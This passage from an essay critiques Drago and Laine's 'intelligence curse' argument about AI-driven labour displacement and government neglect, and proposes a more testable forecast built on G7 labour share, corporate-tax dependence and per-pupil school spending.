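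These replies justify publishing scenarios and acting on uncertain risks, but not leaving every claim too vague to check. A writer can keep the scenario and add a few forecasts about the steps leading to it.

### A forecast that could fail

Drago and Laine forecast that powerful actors "will lose their incentives to invest in people". They write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75%. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average revenue of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

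This is more than most forecasters offer, but the sign has two problems. It would count Norway as cursed, although Drago and Laine praise Norway for turning oil into high living standards for everyone. It also can't distinguish growth in corporate taxes from a collapse in other taxes. Corporate taxes could rise from 11.5% of revenue to 30% because they had more than tripled, which would give the government 26% more money to spend, or because all other taxes had fallen by 70%, which would cut total revenue by 62%.

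A better forecast would separate the economic change from what governments do about it. The thresholds and probabilities here are illustrative, and Drago and Laine might well want higher probabilities:

| Part | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| Actor | The national governments of at least two G7 countries |
| Mechanism | Companies replace workers with AI, and labour's share of national income falls at least 10 percentage points below its 2025 level |
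| Dependence | Corporate taxes supply at least 30% of government revenue, and ten or fewer companies pay at least half of them |
| Neglect | Public spending per school pupil, after inflation, is at least a quarter below its 2025 level |
| Date and probability | All of this in the same year: 1% by the end of 2030, 5% by 2035, 15% by 2040 |

Limiting the forecast to the G7 excludes small countries such as Ireland, where a few multinationals already pay a large share of the tax. Measuring spending per pupil avoids mistaking the effect of a falling birth rate for neglect. Most of the figures come from routine national statistics, but the share of tax that ten companies pay may be harder to find. The forecaster should therefore agree with a sceptic in advance on how to estimate it from company accounts.

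The forecast leaves out coups, surveillance and the possibility that entrenched rulers could never be removed. Drago and Laine could reasonably say that it misses the worst outcomes they fear. But it tests the part of their argument that the rest depends on, and each of its predictions can fail separately. If school spending collapses while wages and corporate taxes stay much as they are, something other than the intelligence curse is responsible. If everything the forecast predicts happens in 2043, it was premature. If wages collapse, corporate taxes pass 30% and schools get more money than before, Drago and Laine will have been right about the economy but wrong about how governments would spend the money.
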